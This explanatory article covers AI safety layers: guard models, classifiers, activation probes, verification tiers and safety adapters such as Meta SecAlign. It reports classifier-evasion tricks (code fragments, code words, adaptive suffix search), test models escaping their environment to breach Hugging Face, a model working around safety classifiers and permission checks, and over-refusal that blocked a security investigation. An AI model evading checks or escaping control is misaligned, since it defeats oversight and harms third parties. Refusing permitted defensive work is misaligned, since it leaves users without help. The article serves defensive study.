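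Published error rates for real guards can be far higher than 0.1%. In an in-house English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to Meta's figures, which NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model. At those rates, a service handling a million replies, 100 of them harmful, would block 69 harmful replies and about 110,000 legitimate ones. The real number of wrongly blocked replies would probably be lower, since safety tests tend to include more borderline material than everyday traffic. A deployer can estimate it by running the guard on a sample of its own traffic without blocking anything and having people check what it flags.

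F1 scores don't reveal this problem because harmful examples are common in the test sets. In Qwen's set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, for example, 862 of 1,412 are harmful.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Unlike a filter, a limit on the assistant's email program doesn't have to recognise an attack in order to stop it.

CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to the agent's whole plan. In the hotel example, one model would read only the customer's request and write a short program to fetch the page, find the cancellation terms and email them to the customer. A second model, which can't use tools, would read the web page and return the terms. The software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call.

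If the page contains an instruction to send the guest's details to another address, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot send email or change the plan. The page could still list false cancellation terms, which the assistant would pass on. The design also works poorly when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in outside text, such as a colleague's email.

Someone also has to write the policies. Chen and colleagues observe that defences built around a model require knowledge of the application, which limits where people can use them. They consider defences trained into the model more effective at present. But that judgement covers detectors and warning prompts as well as limits on actions, so it may not apply to CaMeL. They add that a developer can use both kinds together. A deployer can build a system like CaMeL around an API-only model because the system doesn't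 need the model's weights.

### Matching the layers to the three cases

When an honest operator is worried about the model's own mistakes, training is a sensible place to start because it can improve every answer at no running cost. The deployer can then add filters and rules for its own product. A deployer that fine-tunes the model should repeat its safety tests afterwards, because Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken the safeguards.

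When a third party attacks an honest operator, the strongest defense combines a model trained to resist injected instructions with firm limits on its tools. Training and filters reduce the number of successful attacks, and the limits reduce the damage from those that still succeed. Actions that are hard to undo and that no simple rule can cover should require a person's approval.

If the operator is hostile, the form of access matters most. An API provider can keep its filters running and close the operator's account. Anthropic, for example, runs filters called Constitutional Classifiers around its own models. An operator who has the weights is not subject to these controls and can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers can at most hope to make that fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

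Releasing removable safety layers with open weights is still worthwhile, because honest operators have a reason to keep them and unskilled misusers may fail to remove them. Casper and colleagues describe external filters as potentially "very valuable" to release with a model.

However, the deterrent to unskilled misusers is fragile. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so an unskilled misuser may only have to find one of them. Hardware is a further obstacle to misusing the largest models, and Tse and colleagues expect that misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

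A creator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release therefore shouldn't count on a removable layer to restrain a determined operator. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability thresholds for open-weight models for a similar reason.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Some critics doubt that even a permanent safeguard in the weights could prevent most misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. To be sure of not writing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

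They make a similar point about disinformation. Even if a model never produced a false statement, a propagandist could use it to summarise true news stories and then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Their view resembles traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system for the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety covers what a general model might do in any application, such as explain how to make a bomb.

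Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Their main examples for phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. An attacker with full control of the model can switch off a filter that comes with it, but not an email scanner, because the recipient's email provider runs the scanner.

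Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, where the operator is usually honest. They accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to generate it. Sexual images of real people are a harder case because the model can't determine whether the person consented. Many model creators therefore block all nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, but a ban on writing emails would be hard to justify.

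O'Keefe replies, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. That seems right, and agents allow a stronger reply. The phishing example works because the attacker gives the model only a harmless-looking part of the job. An agent that has to research the victim, write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords receives enough information to recognise the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommended that testers watch for models able to automate a chain of steps like this.

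An attacker could hide the purpose by splitting the job into separate requests, but would then have to plan the attack and put the pieces together, which an unskilled attacker may need the model to do. Refusals can therefore be useful against agents that carry out whole tasks, even if they do little to stop someone who only wants help with an email.

On an API, the provider may also be able to connect the separate requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. Investigators have a much easier task than judging each request as it arrives, because they can examine hundreds of requests from one account and evidence from an attack that has already happened. If the attacker runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, no provider sees the requests, and only defences such as the recipient's email scanner can stop the phishing email.

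## Building safety layers for a model served only through an API

A creator that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can run every kind of safety layer at the same time. The table lists what the creator can do while the model is running, then afterwards.

| Stage | Information it uses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | The model declines to answer |
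| Activation probe | The model's activations | Software flags the exchange for a closer check |
| Input and output classifiers | The text of the prompt and reply | Software blocks the prompt or stops the reply partway |
| Account monitoring | Many requests from one account | The creator restricts or closes the account |
| Verified-user tiers | Evidence of who the customer is | The creator relaxes some filters for that customer |
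| Patches | Reports of attacks and false refusals | The creator retrains a classifier or the model for everyone |
| Withdrawal | Evidence that the other layers aren't enough | The creator stops serving the model |

Refusal training isn't enough by itself. Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too easy to defeat, and refusals can get worse from one model version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest Claude model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat app improved the results. Deployers who use the API write their own instructions, so they may need to include similar ones.

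Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request shows, including mistakes by the creator and the model. Anthropic used a language model to grade a sample of traffic in which people were looking for software vulnerabilities, to see how often its filters blocked defensive work. Its internal monitoring also caught the new model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

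Withdrawing the model is the most drastic of these powers, and someone other than the creator may decide to use it. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. The administration could cut off access through a single company because both models were API-only.

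### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a document that defines harmful and permissible content. Anthropic uses it to generate large numbers of example prompts and replies, and trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, staff can revise the document and generate new examples. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply as the model produced it.

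*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor, reports that the earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Further testing revealed two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through computer code and tell the model to reassemble it, so that the input classifier saw only harmless fragments. An attacker could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt.

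Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still found this worrying, because such a wide gap between two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that degrades the answers less.

The first change replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This made code words easier to spot but cost 50% more to run. The second change added a smaller classifier that screened traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. In the final design, an activation probe screens every exchange first and passes about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model.

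A probe of this kind is difficult to train because it has to score every token, while the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, since it appears once under each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's error in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's average raw score over the latest 16 tokens. A higher *z* means that the probe rates the text as more harmful. Tokens that look harmless therefore count for very little in training, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which suits a system in which one flag is enough to stop a reply.

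The probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe and the separate classifier also make more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers do, which makes them a better pair. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both raw scores:

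final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each design. The attackers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

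| Design | Computing cost, compared with the first row | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If attackers had succeeded against the final design as often as against the first, they would have found three or four high-risk attacks rather than one, and that difference could be luck. The designs are also hard to compare because they protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions along the way. Nobody in the programme found an attack on the final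 design that worked on all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. They found none on the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

How much the refusal rate improved depends on which system the final design is compared with. The paper compares the final design's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but a later system with the same two-classifier structure had a rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, during which the classifiers recorded verdicts without acting on them. That figure includes harmful requests that the system was right to flag, so the rate of false refusals would be somewhat lower.

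### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes for Gemini have a narrower scope than Anthropic's. The Gemini probes analyze only the prompt, so they can't detect a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent.

The table compares the probe the team selected for further study with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The first three rows give the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, and the rest give the share of attacks missed. All results come from test sets, not live Gemini traffic.

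| Test | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
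| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and training a probe on prompts that long took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected probe, which uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, was trained only on short prompts but still caught 97% of the attacks in long ones.

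The probe did much worse on attacks that build up over several turns and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both, which is a good reason to use a language model as a second check. When the probe passed only its uncertain cases to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe decides the clear cases by itself here, whereas Anthropic's system never blocks an exchange on its own probe's score alone.

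To set the probe's threshold, the team also weighted each kind of error by how much it mattered, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. The high weight for ordinary traffic makes sense because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. But these weights also mean that security professionals will be blocked more often than other users, which Kramár and colleagues consider acceptable if it happens occasionally.

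### One set of weights, several defaults

A creator can reduce this burden by giving different customers different filters. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed higher-risk requests to a less capable model, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted.

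Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone. For cybersecurity, it uses a two-stage filter modelled on its Constitutional Classifiers, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained classifier helps decide what to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

The default greatly affects what a customer can do. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's own defences. Fable 5.1's filters intervened so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that it performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't report separate scores for it.

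Fable 5.1's rules are meant to separate defenders from attackers by the task they request. The filters let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, since people who have the source code are more often defending it. They block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers use that technique more. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs.

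Anthropic relaxes Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted through its Life Sciences Verification Program. At release, it planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future" through its Cyber Verification Program. It makes sense to vet customers outside the model, because Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, and so might accept an attacker's false claim to be a defender.

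Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a restricted product built on the same model, Mythos 5.1. It scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it, so they benefit from the model's cyber skills without direct access to the model.

OpenAI likewise limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber features when it released the model in September 2026.

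Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and working to improve them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These are Anthropic's own figures, and fewer interventions don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. The system card reports that false alarms have fallen since Fable 5's launch, but also that Fable 5.1's filters are more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks.

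### What API customers can and can't change

On all the main APIs, customers can choose a model, write its standing instructions, limit its tools and add their own filters. Other options depend on the vendor.

| Vendor | What customers can set | What they can apply for | What stays under the vendor's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thresholds for five adjustable filters on the Gemini API | | The block on content that endangers children |
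| Anthropic | More of their data handling and logging, starting with Fable 5.1 | Looser biology or cyber filters | The probe, the classifier and the rules for switching models |
| OpenAI | Developer instructions, within OpenAI's own rules | Looser cyber restrictions | The classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity |

TechSpot reports that Anthropic's safety controls remain active when customers use its new data controls. According to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, advice for security teams from the technology company WWT, Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programmes still block ransomware and mass data theft for everyone, including verified users.

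Customers can't inspect a vendor's probe as it runs or retrain the vendor's classifier on their own wrongly refused requests. In the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a programmer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about new configuration options for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, in April 2026. The request triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content", according to the error message the tool returned.

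Deployers can reduce the disruption by keeping a second model available. They should also record which model answered each request, if the API provides that information. Otherwise, a switch to an older model might look like an unexplained drop in quality.

### How safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help them examine a log of more than 17,000 events.

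To investigate its security incident, Hugging Face first tried models behind commercial APIs. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

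The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. Staff used it to reconstruct the attack and identify which credentials the attacker had touched, which took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data and stolen credentials within the company's systems.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had carried out the intrusion during a test of their cyber skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The models escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. The defenders, working with commercial safeguards in place, therefore faced more restrictions than the attacking models.

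David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, responded to the case by arguing that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a company under attack can't have its tools flag its account or refuse to examine malicious code. Platformer reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, partly out of frustration over the case.

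Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has a stake in the argument. But Hugging Face's disclosure was more careful. The company wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. That is good advice for organisations with the hardware and staff to follow it, but a small company may have neither, and needs the commercial models to work.

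OpenAI replied by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, and encouraging others to apply. The Record reports that the programme lets Hugging Face use OpenAI's frontier models with fewer restrictions. For security work that Fable 5.1 won't do, Anthropic recommended using Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program until Mythos 5.1 joined the programme.

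These programmes solve part of the problem, since an analyst who already has verified access may be able to submit attack code that the default filters would block. However, vendors don't always extend that access to their best models. According to the security firm PromptArmor, Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models at the time of the attack, but not Fable 5. Switching a blocked request to another model might not have helped either, because Opus had also refused much of the work.

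WWT says some applicants get approval within one business day, which is quick for vetting but too slow for an attack that spreads over a weekend. It recommends that every company that defends software set up at least one verified account in advance. Even then, the company would have to send its attack logs, and any credentials in them, to the vendor. An organisation that can't allow that still needs a model it can run itself.

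## Shipping a safety adapter with open weights

The creator of an open-weight model can publish a safety adapter alongside the weights to supplement the model's trained refusals. The creator can train the adapter after finishing the main model, compare the model with and without it, and update it without publishing all the weights again. Users can leave the adapter out, so its effect depends heavily on how the creator packages it.

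### What an adapter adds to the weights

Meta, IBM and Samsung have all built safety adapters with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a weight matrix as follows:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns. Training produces two smaller matrices: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets how strongly it applies. W′ is the matrix the model uses with the adapter attached.

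Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, A and B each contain 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights, so together they add 524,288, about 3% of the original matrix. A creator can reduce the total by adapting only some of the model's matrices. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) did this in *LoRA-Guard* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding only about 10 million weights.

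Meta's adapter for a Llama model of the same size uses r = 64 and α = 8, so the software adds one-eighth of BA to each matrix. Setting α to 4 halves the change. At α = 0, W′ equals W and the model is undefended. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone building an agent on the adapter can choose α without further training. That person sets the default for everyone who uses the agent. In their tests on a larger Llama model, raising α steadily reduced attacks and barely affected ordinary performance, so a deployer would gain little by lowering it.

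The creator can also do the addition once and publish only W′. A merged model has no α to adjust and needs no more computation than the original. Merging doesn't make the defence permanent, though, because anyone with a copy of the original weights can use those instead.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Meta SecAlign, a project by Chen and colleagues at Meta and UC Berkeley, shows how a creator can build a safety adapter. A 2026 revision of their paper covers Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The adapters defend against prompt injection, but not against users who ask for something harmful.

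The first step is to give outside data its own place in the prompt. Before a model reads a conversation, software formats it with a chat template, which marks each message with a role such as "system" or "user". Chen and colleagues added a role called "input". The hotel assistant's software would put the customer's request in the user role and the hotel's web page in the input role. The new label has no effect until the model learns to follow instructions in the user role but not in the input role.

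Chen and colleagues made 19,157 training examples from a public dataset of instructions paired with data. In each example, they inserted an unrelated instruction from elsewhere in the dataset into the data. For instance, one instruction asks for a recipe and supplies the word "Omelette" as data, to which they might add "What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred reply is an omelette recipe, and the rejected reply is about yoga. The injected questions are harmless because the model is learning whose instructions to follow, not which instructions are dangerous.

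The training method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. For each reply, the software calculates a gain, which is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. The adapter's weights then change to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply))

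Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely. Measuring both likelihoods against the original model discourages the trained model from drifting too far from it. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and training the smaller one took less than half an hour.

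The original method, described in *SecAlign* (2024), always put the injected instruction at the end of the data in each training example. When Chen and colleagues trained the larger model this way, it learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools to do office and household tasks, the last instruction is the user's own request, so the model sometimes returned an empty reply. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning of the data raised the share of tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

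The original method used training replies from an old OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues instead had the undefended Llama model write both the preferred and the rejected replies, by giving it each task separately. When they tried replies from GPT-5, a much stronger model, attacks succeeded in 36.2% of cases on one test, compared with 4.0% using Llama's own replies. Their explanation is that replies in another model's style push the training towards imitating that style instead of resisting attacks. If that is right, a creator doesn't need access to a stronger model to build an adapter like this.

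### What Meta's adapter stops and what it costs

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Test | What the attacker wants | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | The model prints a set phrase | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| SEP | The model follows one of about 9,100 varied instructions | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker | The model answers a request hidden in a document | 19.6% | 0.2% |
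| InjecAgent | An agent calls a malicious tool | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | An agent working on a longer task calls a malicious tool | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| WASP | A web-browsing agent completes the attacker's task | 2.4% | 0% |

In both columns, the InjecAgent and AgentDojo runs also used a simple external defence, which repeats the user's request after each piece of outside data. Chen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold without it.

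Ordinary performance fell only slightly. The largest drop across eight tests was 2.7 percentage points, on WASP, where the defended agent completed 22 of 37 ordinary tasks and the undefended one completed 23. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, the score fell from 50% to 48%. The model also got much better at rewriting sentences that contain instructions without following those instructions. This matters because legitimate text can contain instructions, such as a hotel's page telling guests to call reception.

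On AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 59.8% to 84.5%. This probably isn't a general benefit of the defence, because scores fell by one or two points when Chen and colleagues applied it to two Qwen models and a Llama 4 model. Before the defensive training, the Llama model whose score rose often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating one. Chen and colleagues don't know why the training fixed this.

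Attack success rates can be misleading without these scores on ordinary tasks. A model trained with the original SecAlign method had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, better than the new adapter's 1.9%. But it completed only 6.2% of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that rarely completes any task is unlikely to complete an attacker's.

The smaller adapter lowers scores more on some tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues report in its model card, *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, that the score fell from 79.1% to 74.5% on IFEval, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions.

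All the attacks in the table are fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt succeed much more often. Chen and colleagues tested an automated search that adds meaningless characters to the injected instruction and adjusts them for up to 500 rounds, until the model follows the instruction. It succeeded in 47.1% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter model with the adapter, compared with 98.1% without it, and in 20.7% against the smaller model with its adapter. The smaller adapter's model card lists a success rate of only 0.5% for an attack labelled "adaptive" on the same test, so deployers need to check which attack a figure refers to.

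Chen and colleagues call the attacker in this search unrealistically strong because the search needs the model's weights. That is fair for an API-only model but less so for a downloadable adapter. An attacker with a copy can run the search in private and then only has to guess how the travel company's software builds its prompts. Open weights also help defenders find weaknesses, but they make the results against adaptive attacks more relevant.

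Other researchers have since broken defences like this one with reinforcement learning and other kinds of search. Instructions hidden in images have also worked against a Qwen model that Chen and colleagues defended with the same method. They acknowledge that prompt injection "is not solved", and the original SecAlign paper doesn't present the method as a complete defence either. The travel company should therefore keep its limit on who the assistant can email, even with the adapter attached.

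### How Meta released the adapter

Meta publishes the smaller adapter separately from the Llama model it modifies. To download it, users must accept Meta's conditions and supply their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. The adapters' licences now allow commercial use, a change that Chen and colleagues announce on the model card. A company that rejected an earlier version because of its licence may therefore want to read the current terms.

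The sample code on the card sends the model the same question twice, first without the adapter and then with it. The second request adds only one argument, which names the adapter. A developer who leaves out that argument gets the ordinary Llama model. The adapter is therefore optional in this release, and by default the model has no protection beyond Llama's own training.

Besides attaching the adapter, the developer has to use Meta's modified chat template, put all untrusted text in the input role, and remove any special markers from that text that could make it look like a new message. Mistakes are easy to miss. If the travel company's software put the hotel's page in the user role, the assistant would probably still answer customers normally, but nothing would mark the page as untrusted. The company can check by adding a harmless instruction to a test page, such as to end the reply with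 a particular word, and seeing whether the assistant follows it.

A similar problem arises when a customer pastes a suspicious email into the chat. The pasted text arrives in the user role along with the customer's request, and Chen and colleagues say their method can't protect a system that has to infer which part of a message to trust.

### Adapters that detect harm

Meta's adapter changes the model's replies directly. An adapter can instead detect harm and leave other software to act on the result. Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung designed LoRA-Guard this way for phones, which often lack the memory for a separate guard model.

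When the adapter is off, the phone runs the original chat model unchanged, so the guard can't make ordinary answers worse. To check an exchange, the software switches the adapter on and replaces the model's last layer, which normally produces words, with one that produces a harmfulness score. This guard needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer additional weights than a separate guard model.

On the BeaverTails test set, the 8-billion-parameter version of LoRA-Guard caught 88% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3, a separate guard with 8 billion parameters, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 3%. The comparison favours LoRA-Guard, which was trained on other examples from the same dataset. On a test set from OpenAI, LoRA-Guard again raised considerably more false alarms than Llama Guard 3, and Elesedy and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails has a low threshold for labelling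 content as unsafe. A deployer would probably need to retrain the adapter on examples from its own product.

LoRA-Guard saves memory but not much computation. Attaching a LoRA adapter changes the activations throughout the model, so the software has to run the conversation through the model a second time to get a safety verdict.

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid the second run. Their design, from Apple, places a small network of 25 million parameters beside the main model. The small network reads the main model's activations at every layer but never changes them, so one run of the main model can produce both the reply and the activations needed for the safety check. The small network works like a larger and more capable activation probe.

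They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Classifier | Added computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe replies | Errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, 25 million parameters | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
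| Simple activation probe | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Apple's side network | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The side network roughly matches the large guard while using less than a hundredth of the computing resources. Krishna and colleagues caution that they may not have found the best way to train the large guard, so its slightly lower scores on unsafe prompts and replies don't prove it is worse. The simple probe does nearly as well on hate speech. The larger side network is most useful for finding errors in summaries, where the small separate guard is only a little better than guessing.

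### Switching alignment on only when it is needed

To keep safety training from affecting replies to harmless requests, Krishna and colleagues tried using two side networks, one to detect unsafe prompts and another to steer the replies. Both the main model and the steering network give every possible next token a score, and the software blends the scores:

blended score = λ × main model's score + (1 − λ) × steering network's score

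At λ = 1 the main model generates the reply alone, and at λ = 0 the steering network takes over. The detector sets λ to 1 for prompts it classifies as safe and to a lower value for those it classifies as unsafe. A higher λ means less protection, the opposite of α in Meta's adapter.

They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. StrongREJECT measures how much specific, convincing help a model gives with forbidden requests. An ordinary LoRA adapter, attached all the time, reduced the model's StrongREJECT score by 93%, but the model kept only 90% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. With the two side networks, the StrongREJECT score fell by the same 93%, the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score, and the added computation was less than 2%.

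Some of the safety improvement may come from bad answers rather than refusals. When the steering network ran on every prompt, conversation quality fell quickly as its share of the blend increased, and useless answers also score low on StrongREJECT. A useless answer to a harmful request does no damage, but a customer might also get one if the detector misjudges a harmless request. A larger adapter that copies the model's last two layers produced better replies. With the detector switching it on, it reduced the StrongREJECT score by 83% with no discernible loss on MT-Bench, for less than 8% more computation.

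The design also depends heavily on the detector. If the detector classifies a jailbreak as safe, the main model answers alone, and Zephyr has almost no safety training. A creator using this design with open weights would do better to start from a model that already refuses harmful requests.

### IBM's Guardian Library and Granite Switch

IBM offers detection adapters for its own open-weight Granite models. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* introduces three collections of adapters for the Granite 4.1 models, including the Guardian Library, which checks for safety, factual accuracy and policy compliance without a separate guard model. IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* describes four adapters for an earlier small model, Granite 4.0 Micro. The main one, Guardian Core, scores prompts and replies on criteria such as violence, jailbreaking and faulty tool calls, in a fixed format that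 other software can read. IBM also publishes standalone Granite Guardian models for people who prefer a separate guard.

Some of IBM's adapters use a variant called activated LoRA, which avoids processing the conversation twice. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Switching on an ordinary LoRA adapter changes the weights that produced those results, so the model has to recalculate them. An activated LoRA adapter applies only to text after a special activation token. The model processes everything before that token with its original weights, so it can reuse the stored results.

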